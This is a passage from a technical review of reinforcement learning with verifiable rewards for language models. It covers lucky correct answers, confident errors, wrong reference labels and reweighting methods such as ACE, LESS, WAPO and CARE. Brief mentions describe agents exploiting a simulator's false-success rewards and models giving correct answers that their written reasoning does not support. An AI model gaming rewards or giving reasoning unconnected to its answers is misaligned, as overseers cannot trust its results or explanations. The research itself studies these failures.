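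Wang and colleagues suspect that GRPO teaches the policy to pick answer letters without regard to its own working. In one example, the GRPO-trained model correctly finds that the largest factor of 54,321, other than itself, is 18,107, but then chooses option B, although 18,107 is option C. The SignBalance model chooses C. This is one of two examples they selected, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

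### Does a high guess rate spoil training?

The teams behind two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, avoid the problem by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open ones. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They cut ten-option questions down to two, four, six or eight options, trained two models on each version, and tested them on all versions.

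On the ten-option test, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.4% after training on questions with two options, 56.2% after four and 58.6% after ten. Part of this gap comes from the mismatch in format, since models did best on average when training and test questions had the same number of options. Guessing may also contribute, because the guess rate falls from 50% with two options to 10% with ten. But it can't explain why training on more options than the test had also lowered scores.

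Guo and colleagues then trained on two-option questions, which held the guess rate at 50%, and changed only how tempting the wrong option was. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.9% on the ten-option test after training with the least tempting wrong options and 47.0% after training with the most tempting. Llama scored 49.4% and 53.2%. When the wrong option is easy to dismiss, flawed reasoning reaches the right answer far more than half the time, but when it is tempting, flawed reasoning is more likely to choose it and be marked wrong. These results are evidence that easy elimination harms training, and they suggest that blind guessing does less damage than its frequency implies.

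### Reasoning that does not secure the answer

Even on open questions with a reliable verifier, a policy can stop reasoning too early and commit to an answer that happens to be right. Researchers at NVIDIA measured this in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*. They collected rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, kept the first 90% of each rollout's reasoning, and had the model finish it several times. They grouped the results by problem difficulty and original rollout length.

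For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, the new continuations succeeded only about 74% of the time. Longer rollouts were more reliable. Rewarding brevity makes matters worse because it favours the successes least likely to recur. The reverse problem also occurred, in which a wrong rollout contained reasoning from which the model could often reach the right answer.

The 74% average does not mean that 26% of these answers were lucky, because it would be the same if every prefix led to the right answer about three times in four, or if 74% of the prefixes always did and the rest never did. Judging luck also requires knowing how often the policy solves the problem from scratch. If it succeeds 20% of the time from scratch and 74% of the time from a certain prefix, most of that 74% chance comes from the reasoning in the prefix, and the answer may be a rare valid solution with a difficult last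 step.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, make this comparison along the whole rollout. They stop the reasoning every 16 tokens, sample 16 continuations and record how often each final answer appears. An answer is dominant if no other is more frequent. They then sort correct rollouts into four types:

- In a stable success, the right answer is dominant throughout.
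- In a rescue, it is not dominant at the start but is by the end.
- In a detour success, it loses dominance partway and regains it.
- In a fragile success, it is not dominant at the end, and the policy gives it anyway.

A fragile success is the clearest case of luck, because the policy would usually give a different answer after the same reasoning. A rescue may be a rare valid solution. For example, suppose a policy starts a question with a 20% chance of giving the right answer, 18, and a 60% chance of giving 12. If its reasoning raises the chance of 18 to 90%, the success is a rescue. If its reasoning leaves 18 at 30% and 12 at 60%, and the policy happens to write 18, the success is fragile. Both rollouts start with the same chance of success and earn the same reward.

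Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied the method to 16 models on four sets of reasoning questions. Models with similar accuracy had markedly different mixtures of the four types. Rollouts also varied more within a model and task than between models. For example, the fraction of the rollout completed when the policy settled on an answer had a standard deviation of 0.32 within a model and task and 0.16 across models.

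With only sixteen continuations, the wrong answer can easily appear most often when two answers are about equally likely. If the right answer has a 55% chance and a single wrong answer has 45%, the wrong one will be more frequent in about a quarter of such samples, and a correct rollout will be misclassified as fragile. The method also takes too much computation for routine use because it restarts each rollout dozens of times.

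Neither measurement involves training on the rollouts, so they show that lucky answers occur but not that rewarding them does harm. The same is true of the measurements in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which human raters, aided by automatic checks, judged the steps of a seven-billion-parameter model's solutions. Answers that were right despite flawed steps received rewards comparable to those for sound solutions, while sound reasoning with a small final slip scored about as low as a completely bad attempt. Other researchers' step-scoring reward models had the same bias towards the final answer.

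### Replacing the reward with a success rate

The NVIDIA researchers turned their measurement into a training method. They replace each rollout's reward with the average reward of eight continuations from its 90% point. GRPO then standardises these averages as usual.

Suppose a group has two correct rollouts whose continuations succeed at rates of 1.0 and 0.5, and two wrong ones with rates of 0.625 and 0. The mean rate is 0.53. The advantages are 1.31 and −0.09 for the correct rollouts, and 0.26 and −1.49 for the wrong ones. The correct rollout with a rate of 0.5 now has a slightly negative advantage, and the wrong one with a rate of 0.625 has a positive one. To avoid reinforcing a wrong final answer, the trainer replaces that wrong rollout with one of its correct continuations.

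A Nemotron model trained with this method scored 95.4% on AIME 2026, up from 89.6% before training. GRPO reached 91.5% after training on the same mathematics problems. Extra sampling alone doesn't explain the difference, because GRPO with 128 rollouts per question, eight times the usual number, reached only 91.9%. The other model, a Qwen model, scored one point higher with this method than with GRPO on the same test. In four comparisons on coding tests, the difference from GRPO ranged from −0.2 to +2.4 points.

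A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain of 3.9 points is little more than one problem. The researchers also chose checkpoints by their scores on the benchmarks they report. The method rewards near misses as well as penalising lucky answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

The position of the cut mattered a lot. Keeping 25% of the reasoning or less made the model worse than before training, and keeping 99% gave only 90.6% on AIME 2026. Very early and very late cuts provide little information about the reasoning itself.

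Eight continuations also give an imprecise score. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) simulates eight rollouts of known quality. One had a true success rate of 55% and should have received an advantage of +0.24. With eight continuations per rollout, its estimated advantage was often negative, because the sampling error can easily exceed the differences between rollouts. When the simulated rollouts were very close in quality, even 512 continuations each failed to give all eight advantages the right sign half the time. The method is therefore better at detecting large differences than at ranking rollouts of similar quality.

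### Luck in the environment and the grader

When a model acts through tools, some of its success depends on events it doesn't control. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, defines the luck share as the part of the variation in reward that these events explain:

luck share = variance of the success rate across environment conditions / total variance of the reward

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when the tools work properly and 30% when they don't, and each condition occurs half the time. The overall success rate is 60%. The variance of the success rate across conditions is 0.09 and the total variance of the outcome is 0.24, so the luck share is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

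Sakib trained a two-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated office where a quarter of eligible tool calls hit a fault. To measure the luck share, meaning the share of variation in reward that comes from the faults, Sakib fixed eight fault schedules for each of 16 tasks and ran the policy eight times under each schedule. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after 100 steps. It is not the fraction of successes that were lucky. The remaining variation includes randomness from the policy's own sampling, so it doesn't measure skill alone.

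In a separate condition, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and the grader rejects one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.47 and the others +0.35 each. Without the grading error, all eight advantages would be zero. Grading errors created such differences in 56% of the groups in which every rollout was correct.

Sakib's remedy is to pair the rollouts in a group, so that they all face the same schedule of faults and grading errors. They then differ only in what the policy does and how the environment responds. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards by a fraction equal to the luck share.

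Under tool faults, the paired runs reached a final success rate of 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary runs. The paired runs did better in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. But the test Sakib had registered in advance used average success over the whole of training, and required the paired runs to do better in every comparison. They fell just short in one, so the result did not meet the criterion. With grading errors, the difference in average success was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which also did not meet it.

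Pairing can also leave a group with no training signal, because all of its rollouts may fail when they share the same severe fault. Under tool faults, 52% to 54% of paired groups had uniform rewards, compared with about 13% of ordinary groups. Pairing can also increase the gradient's variance even when it makes comparisons less noisy, and Sakib constructs a small example in which the variance more than doubles.

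Sakib's results show that environmental luck is common but give only weak evidence that it slows learning. Random grading errors seem to have done little damage. The ordinary runs with a faulty grader scored 88.0% on a clean test, compared with 89.9% for a reference trained without noise.

Errors that favour the policy may be more harmful than errors that count against it. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) trained agents in a simulated environment that sometimes reported success when the real environment would have reported failure. Correcting these false successes in a random half of the groups raised the agent's score from 45.0% to 60.5%. Correcting false failures instead raised it to 52.5%. This is direct evidence of harm, because the comparison changes only the faulty rewards. Correcting both kinds gave 55.0%, less than correcting false successes alone,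 so differences of a few points between the corrected runs may be noise. A simulator's false successes can also follow a pattern that the agent learns to exploit, which makes them worse than random ones.

### What outcome rewards teach about reasoning

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compared rewards from a real checker with rewards from a lottery that ignored the quality of the model's work. Both had the same expected reward at the start of training. Training with the checker made the model's attempts valid more often, while training with the lottery left their validity at the level of the untrained model.

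In ordinary RLVR, the reward depends partly on reasoning and partly on luck, and its effect on reasoning is mixed. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions with images and text. RLVR raised the share of correct answers, but the share that were both correct and consistent with the model's reasoning did not change. The increase came from correct answers with inconsistent reasoning, which became much more frequent. When correct rollouts were also rewarded according to how their reasoning compared with that of other correct rollouts, 54.7% of answers were both correct and consistent, compared with 47.4% under plain RLVR.

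In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. They cut the reasoning short at each token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. If the two hardly differ at any point, the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason. They also tested whether a second model, given only the reasoning, could reach the same answer as when it also had the question.

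After RLVR on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms, the first measure had fallen on 19 and the second on 17. This shows that outcome rewards can leave reasoning unused or too vague to check, but not that the answers were lucky. On the tasks where both measures ended near zero, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the policy had learned to solve those tasks without the written steps.

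Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One, tested on eight tasks with very low scores, was to train the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before RLVR. RLVR then raised the second measure to about 0.65, but without the worked solutions the measure fell below 0.1. The other remedy was to add either measure to the reward, which improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same.

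Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during its training. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on outcomes had neither improved nor damaged the model's internal representation of mistakes.

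On some questions, the policy keeps producing correct answers but learns almost nothing from them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied questions that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The smallest of their three models produced some correct rollouts on 30% of these questions during training, but its success rate on them was still below 10% at the end. It improved steadily on another 26%. On the questions where the success rate did not improve, rollouts with correct answers often contained incoherent or wrong steps.

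More successes did not close the gap. It remained when Chen and colleagues gave every question exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing old successes when necessary, and when they drew 64 rollouts per question or relaxed the clipping. These questions did differ in the direction of their gradients, which had little in common with those of other questions, so learning other questions did not help with these.

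Confidence would not have identified these successes. Chen and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of correct rollouts had similar distributions on easy questions, on hard questions that improved and on hard questions that did not. Their results mostly show wasted training rather than damage. With longer training, however, the policy may have memorised the answers to some of the hard questions that had not improved, because success on them rose suddenly while accuracy on held-out problems fell.

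### The case for and against rare successes

Noise is another reason, besides luck, to distrust a rare success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recover from misleading passages inserted into their reasoning. At first the models almost never recover, so most groups contain no success and give GRPO nothing to learn from. If the success rate is 1%, a group of eight rollouts has only an 8% chance of containing a success, and a 50% chance would take 69 rollouts. Chance then mostly determines which questions produce a success in a given step.

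Li and colleagues also calculate how much the policy gains from reinforcing a successful passage w. To first order,

gain ≈ α · ω · π(w) · ‖∇ log π(w)‖²

where α is the step size, ω is the weight on the passage, π(w) is the policy's probability for it, and the last factor is the squared size of its gradient. With gradients of similar size, reinforcing a passage with a probability of 10% gains 100 times as much as reinforcing one with a probability of 0.1%. Li and colleagues therefore train on repairs that the model writes itself, which it finds more probable than those of a stronger model.

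This calculation covers a single small step, so it leaves out the later gains that become possible once the policy uses a rare method regularly. It supports making rare successes more frequent before relying on them, but it doesn't justify discarding them.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO gives rare successes too little weight. The researchers took 50 questions from each of two mathematics sets, choosing ones that a model had answered correctly in one of eight rollouts, and then drew 128 rollouts for each question. On 24 questions from one set and 15 from the other, the model succeeded fewer than 16 times in 128. These questions were harder than the first eight rollouts had suggested, so GRPO's formula would have given their successes a larger advantage if it had used the more accurate success rate. On the other 26 and 35 questions, the success rate was at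 or above the original estimate, so the lone successes had already received at least as much weight as the more accurate rate would justify.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for keeping rare successes. It examines how a policy comes to adopt a method that it rarely uses at first. The best predictor of adoption was the number of groups in which at least one rollout succeeded with that method. A second success in the same group added little. The policy adopted the method in one of ten runs when it trained on 400 problems once each, and in all ten when it trained on the same problems eight times each. A filter that drops improbable successes would remove many of the groups on which this learning depends.

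## What should be done with answers that are wrong but stable?

A stable incorrect answer is one that the verifier rejects but the policy gives repeatedly or with high confidence. Penalising these answers more than tentative errors helped somewhat in experiments, mainly on pass@k. But heavier penalties can suppress sound reasoning, have no effect when every rollout in a group is wrong, and do harm when the reference answer is mistaken.

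### How training makes an error stable

GRPO can make an error more likely through text that correct and wrong rollouts share, even though it gives wrong rollouts a negative advantage whenever their group contains a success. Rewarding a correct rollout reinforces everything in it, including passages that often lead to errors. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined low-entropy segments, which are stretches of text that a model writes with little uncertainty. In rollouts for the same question, an appeal to the Pythagorean theorem appeared in both correct and wrong answers, while one repeated multiplication appeared only in wrong ones. The paper also found that the entropy of wrong rollouts fell towards that of correct ones during GRPO training.

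Penalising a rare error can also strengthen a common one, because probabilities must sum to one. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, work out where the lost probability goes. If the policy samples token s, a small update of size η changes the probability of another token i by

Δp_i ≈ η · A · p_i · (S − p_s − p_i)

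where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Suppose a confident error has a probability of 0.6, the right choice 0.3 and a rare error 0.1, so S is 0.46. Penalising the rare error with A = −1 changes the confident error by +0.144η and the right choice by −0.018η. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes the same concentrating effect. The policy samples the confident error more often than the rare one, so on average the penalties still lower it. The effect matters most in updates where the confident error happens not to appear.

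The model also uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit that earns rewards on one question can spread to another where it leads to a wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes further and argues that rewarding whole answers for correctness inherently causes overconfidence.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, found that wrong rollouts can end up more confident than correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per question. They looked only at critical tokens, which are among the 10% most uncertain in their rollout and have a log-probability that differs from the untrained model's by at least 0.3. Mean entropy at these tokens began near 1.6 and fell throughout training, but it fell faster and ended lower in wrong rollouts than in correct ones.

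This comparison pools different questions. As the policy learns to answer the easy ones, a growing share of wrong rollouts comes from hard ones, so some of the gap may reflect this change in the mix of questions. The result shows that the policy is confident in its late errors, but not that its confidence in any particular error increased.

### A penalty that grows with confidence

Xu and colleagues propose the Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE), which uses their score c, the shift in a rollout's log-probability since the reference model, averaged over its tokens. For a wrong rollout, ACE replaces the GRPO advantage A with

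A · (1 + α · log(1 + exp(c)))

Correct rollouts keep their usual advantage. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty and is 1 by default. In a group with two correct and six wrong rollouts, GRPO gives each wrong rollout −0.58, and ACE changes this as follows:

| Mean shift c | Factor | New advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | −0.76 |
| 0 | 1.69 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 2.31 | −1.34 |

ACE's penalty factor exceeds one even when the shift is zero, and even for errors that training has already made less likely. Every shift is zero at the start of training, so ACE makes all penalties 69% larger at that point. It therefore also increases the penalties on exploratory errors, although Xu and colleagues say it leaves them "largely untouched".

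At the small per-token shifts that are likely in practice, such as −0.05 and 0.05, the factors are 1.67 and 1.72, so ACE weights all errors almost equally, by about 1.69. Averaged over many groups, a constant factor of 1.69 would multiply a question's expected gradient by 1 + 0.69p, where p is the success rate. That is 1.07 for a question the policy solves 10% of the time and 1.62 for one it solves 90% of the time, so some of ACE's effect could come from larger updates on easy questions.

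Xu and colleagues tested ACE on three models, with both GRPO and DAPO. The table shows pass@32 on MATH-500, in percent, averaged over five training runs for each trained model.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO + ACE | DAPO | DAPO + ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

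ACE's gains over GRPO, 2.2 to 3.0 points, are larger than the variation between runs. Its gains over DAPO are smaller, and some confidence intervals overlap. Pass@1 rose by only about one point, so ACE mainly preserved alternative solutions. For the Llama model, it did not preserve enough of them to match the untrained version's score. On AIME 2025, pass@32 rose by 1.2 to 2.7 points over GRPO, which is less than one problem out of 30.

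ACE also reduced the share of errors that had become more likely since the start of training, as intended. To test whether targeting these errors matters, Xu and colleagues tried a version that raises the penalty only when c is positive. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 93.1% on pass@32, against 91.3% for GRPO and 94.3% for full ACE. Targeting alone gave more than half of the gain. The comparison lacks a run with a constant factor of 1.69, which would show how much a uniform increase in the penalty achieves.

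Increasing the penalty by raising α from 1 to 5 lowered pass@32 from 94.3% to 92.0% and pass@1 from 74.2% to 72.4%, which is below GRPO's 73.4%.

SCARL, from Ke and colleagues, and UCAS, from Xie and colleagues, also penalise confident errors more. *Momentum for Reasoning* introduces ISPO, which instead rewards uncertainty in wrong rollouts. At each critical token, ISPO adds the entropy and subtracts any amount by which that entropy falls below 0.3. An entropy of 0.5 therefore contributes 0.5, and an entropy of 0.1 contributes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Removing the penalty for low entropy lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 55.4% to 51.7%. This supports discouraging confident errors, although two of the tests have only 30 problems each.

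### The case against heavier penalties

A wrong rollout usually contains much sound reasoning. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) notes that wrong rollouts often share long openings with correct ones, so uniform penalties also suppress valid paths. Suppose eight rollouts share an opening and four succeed. Under GRPO, the advantages applied to the opening sum to 4 × 1 − 4 × 1 = 0. Under ACE with zero shifts, they sum to 4 − 4 × 1.69 ≈ −2.8, which penalizes the opening even though it leads to a correct answer half the time. Over many groups, these net penalties largely cancel because other openings receive them too, but each update uses only one group per question.

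Experiments by YSS and colleagues suggest that penalising likely tokens is especially risky. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, applying only one kind of update at a time. When they penalised only the likely tokens in failed rollouts, entropy rose and the model soon produced random text. Penalising only the unlikely tokens helped at first but eventually led to repetitive text. Many likely tokens in a wrong solution are probably grammar or routine algebra, and ACE penalises these along with the mistake. Because ACE also keeps the rewards for correct rollouts, these experiments show a risk but don't establish what ACE would do.

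Xu and colleagues prove that ACE's heavier penalties also increase the variance of the gradient. They show that the useful part of the gradient can grow faster than this noise, but only for small α and assuming that the gradients of overconfident errors align well with the average direction.

One alternative is to penalise only the parts that distinguish wrong rollouts from correct ones. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* proposes LESS, which sets the advantage to zero on low-entropy segments that appear in both correct and wrong rollouts. If a segment appears only in wrong rollouts, LESS multiplies its advantage by the fraction of wrong rollouts that contain it. In a group with three correct and five wrong rollouts, GRPO gives each wrong rollout an advantage of −0.77. LESS gives −0.62 to a segment found in four of the five and −0.15 to a segment found in one. It therefore penalises repeated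 errors more than isolated ones, but never more than GRPO does.

Across three Qwen2.5 models, LESS raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.8 to 3.3 points over GRPO. LESS also changes the weights in correct rollouts, so the gain doesn't show how much the targeted penalties contributed.

*CAS* (2026), a method for training search agents, also avoids raising any penalty. It keeps the full weight on confident errors and halves the weight on low-confidence samples. A confident error then counts twice as much as a low-confidence one, but low-confidence successes also lose half their weight.

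### Training without penalties

Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), proposed by YSS and colleagues, goes further and drops every rollout without a positive advantage. They tested it on three models with three to four billion parameters and say it matches or outperforms GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. On questions that require several searches, WAPO beat the best alternative in five of six comparisons, by 1.2 to 10.6 points, but in mathematics it trailed the best alternative in all six, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

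These results show that a policy can learn well without explicit penalties, partly because reinforcing correct answers already takes probability from wrong ones. Let q be the policy's success rate on a question and ∇q the direction that raises it fastest. If each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward, correct rollouts contribute (1 − q)∇q to the average update and wrong ones contribute q∇q. Penalizing all wrong answers equally therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as rewarding correct ones, so dropping the penalties mainly changes the size and noise of the updates.

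ACE's penalties differ from one error to another, so they can change the average direction, and WAPO doesn't test that. The reward for search questions gives partial credit for overlapping words, so a rollout that WAPO drops may be partly right. WAPO's gains on those questions are therefore even weaker evidence about penalising wrong answers.

The comparison also used unusually loose clipping. YSS and colleagues found that GRPO worked best with a clipping range of 9 instead of the usual 0.2. This sets the lower limit on the probability ratio at 1 − 9 = −8, but the ratio is never negative, so clipping did not limit the penalties. Some of the instability that WAPO avoids may come from this setting.

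### When the rejected answer is right

A stable rejected answer may also be correct, because some reference answers are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the reference is 15. If six of eight rollouts answer 12 and two answer 15, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of −0.58 and each wrong one +1.73. At zero shift, ACE would increase the penalty on each correct rollout to −0.98.

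*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong reference answer active if the policy can produce it, as in this example. If the policy never answers 15, the reference is inactive. All eight rollouts then fail and their advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question, but no wrong answer is rewarded.

They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 problems and replaced some of the references. For active errors, they used wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

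| Share of wrong references | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active errors did more damage at every level and eventually left the model worse than before training. Errors in real datasets are probably active less often, because an annotator's mistake doesn't have to match the policy's.

The harm depends on more than the share of errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared verifiers that also accepted some wrong numbers near the true answer. Verifiers that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the true answer made fewer false acceptances at the start than those that accepted them on both sides, but training with them produced worse models.

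Yang and colleagues use stability to correct wrong reference answers. Their method replaces a reference answer with the policy's majority answer if that answer has most often been the majority answer so far and its share of rollouts has been rising. With half the reference answers wrong, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. More than 90% of the majority answers on the questions it selected were correct.

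ACE and this repair method treat similar evidence in opposite ways. When a rejected answer becomes more likely, ACE penalises it more, while the repair method may adopt it as the new reference. Which is better depends on how often the references are wrong. Suppose, for example, that 5% of references are wrong, and that the policy has a stable correct answer to 60% of those questions and a stable wrong answer to 10% of the others. Then 3% of all questions have a stable rejected answer that is right and 9.5% have one that is wrong, so about a quarter of the stable rejected answers are right. It would be sensible to check the references for these questions before penalising the answers more.

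### When every rollout is wrong

When all rollouts in a group fail, their advantages are zero, so multiplying them by a penalty factor has no effect in the groups where an error is most dominant. In groups with some successes, GRPO penalises common errors least. When seven of eight rollouts are wrong, each wrong one gets an advantage of −0.38, and an ACE factor of 2.31 strengthens this only to −0.87. A single wrong rollout among seven correct ones gets −2.65 before ACE is applied.

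Groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails are common. In a GRPO run by Chen and colleagues, reported in *Momentum for Reasoning*, 24.7% of rollouts were in such groups and so contributed no gradient. A multiplier cannot create a signal in an all-wrong group, so the signal has to come from something else, such as new successes or an added reward. ISPO adds a reward, but GRPO then standardises the added rewards, so even tiny differences between them can produce large advantages, and some wrong rollouts get positive ones.

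### When confidence replaces the labels

Some methods use no reference answers and reward the policy for confident or self-consistent answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, rewarding self-certainty gave an average accuracy of 20.6%, and two rewards for low entropy gave 17.3% and 18.6%, all below the untrained model's 24.8%. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer gave 36.9%, slightly more than GRPO with half its reference answers wrong.

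Majority voting can fail later in training, however. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers, and accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Suppose five rollouts answer 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. The majority label gives each 12 an advantage of +0.77 and each 15 an advantage of −1.29, while the true label would reverse both signs. Training on the majority label therefore makes 12 more likely to win the next vote. The accuracy of the majority labels fell before the models' performance did, as this explanation predicts. Removing the questions with wrong majority labels kept training stable, which is strong evidence that confident errors caused the collapse.

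They then tested whether a few true labels could prevent it. Their method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are reliable. It keeps those answers, obtains true labels for the 20% of questions where a correction should change the advantages most, and drops the remaining questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model size | Untrained | Majority labels | CARE, 20% true labels | All true labels |
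|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Using the same 20% labeling budget on the questions where the policy was most uncertain brought no consistent benefit over choosing questions at random. With the four-billion-parameter model, random choice gave 32.2%, while choosing by the entropy of the answers gave 31.5% and by their average probability 32.7%. This is likely because the policy appears as certain about a stable wrong answer as about a question it has mastered, so choosing by uncertainty directs labels away from the errors that most need them.

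## Should a surprising success count for more?

Several methods give a correct answer more weight when the policy was unsure of it, and some also give a wrong answer more weight when the policy was confident. In published experiments, these methods slowed entropy collapse and usually raised accuracy or pass@k. But few of the experiments isolated the effect of giving surprising successes more weight, and none tested whether those answers were correct by luck.

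### The case for holding back mastered answers

If the policy already answers a question correctly nearly every time, more reinforcement can't raise its accuracy much, but it can still change which correct solutions the policy writes. Suppose a question has two correct solutions, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 goes to wrong answers. Every correct rollout has the same advantage, but the policy samples the likelier solution four times as often. If the advantage is the reward minus its mean, an average update with a step size of 1 raises the likelier solution's raw score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the other's by 0.05, so the gap between them widens even though both are correct.

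*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated this with three correct tokens and 300 steps of GRPO. The total probability of the correct tokens stayed high, but the policy concentrated on fewer of them, and did so faster when their starting probabilities were less equal. A token that became too rare for the policy to sample did not recover. *CoRPO* (2025) summarises similar findings from language models, where training only on correct answers reduced diversity, while only penalising wrong answers improved pass@k at small and large k.

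The argument for penalizing confident errors more heavily is that training makes the policy more confident even when it is wrong. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that after GRPO training, a model was nearly certain of the tokens it sampled, in wrong outputs as well as correct ones.

### Overtraining on solved questions

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much training goes to questions the model has already solved. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per question. The share of questions with at least seven correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, success on the training questions rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

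Over the same period, between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@256 on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%. Early in training, the policy became able to solve some questions that the untrained model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to overtraining. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further updates on the question can't raise pass@256, but they do narrow the policy. This argument is weaker for rare successes, because one success in eight doesn't establish a success rate of 1/8. A policy with a true rate of 1% would have at least one success in eight about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 would be only 92%. Reinforcing a lone success on a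 hard question can therefore still help.

They tested the explanation by training only on questions with a given number of successes. Training on questions the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on the harder tests, while training on questions with more successes tended to lower it. These runs had to use the rewards of +1 and −1 directly as advantages, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all rewards in a group are equal. But GRPO also lost coverage in their experiments, raising pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% while lowering pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%.

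Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each question by how much a higher success rate should still raise pass@16. A question with no successes in eight attempts gets a weight of 6.0, one with a single success gets 2.1, and one with four or more gets no update. Of the methods tested, only this one matched or exceeded the untrained model's pass@256 on all four tests, but its pass@1 was lower than the best alternative's on each test.

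This is good evidence that training on solved questions has a downside, but it is about whole questions. Weighting rollouts within a group is different because it can leave a question's total effect on the model as large as before.

### Two ways to weight by surprise

UCAS, short for Uncertainty-aware Advantage Shaping, changes the advantage in two stages. Xie and colleagues first standardise the confidence scores within each group, as GRPO does with rewards. They then multiply each advantage by a weight that depends on the standardised score z:

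- correct rollout: weight = exp(−αz)
- wrong rollout: weight = exp(αz)

The constant α sets the strength of the weighting. At α = 0.2, a correct rollout gets a weight of 1.22 if its confidence is one standard deviation below average and 0.82 if it is one standard deviation above. For wrong rollouts, the two weights swap.

The second stage works on individual tokens. It rescales the raw logits of the chosen tokens so that the lowest in the rollout becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then subtracts β times each token's rescaled logit from its advantage. In a correct rollout, a clamp keeps the result from falling below zero, so the penalty can weaken a token's reinforcement but not reverse it.

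Xie and colleagues use β = 0.01, so the second stage changes an advantage by at most 0.01. With their groups of 16 rollouts, a correct rollout's advantage is never below about 0.1 after the first stage, so the clamp never takes effect at these settings.

SCARL, short for Sequence Confidence-Aligned Reinforcement Learning, starts from the total log-probability c of each rollout. Ke and colleagues turn these totals into shares of the group's confidence with a softmax:

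p_i = exp(c_i / τσ) / Σ exp(c_j / τσ), summed over all rollouts j in the group

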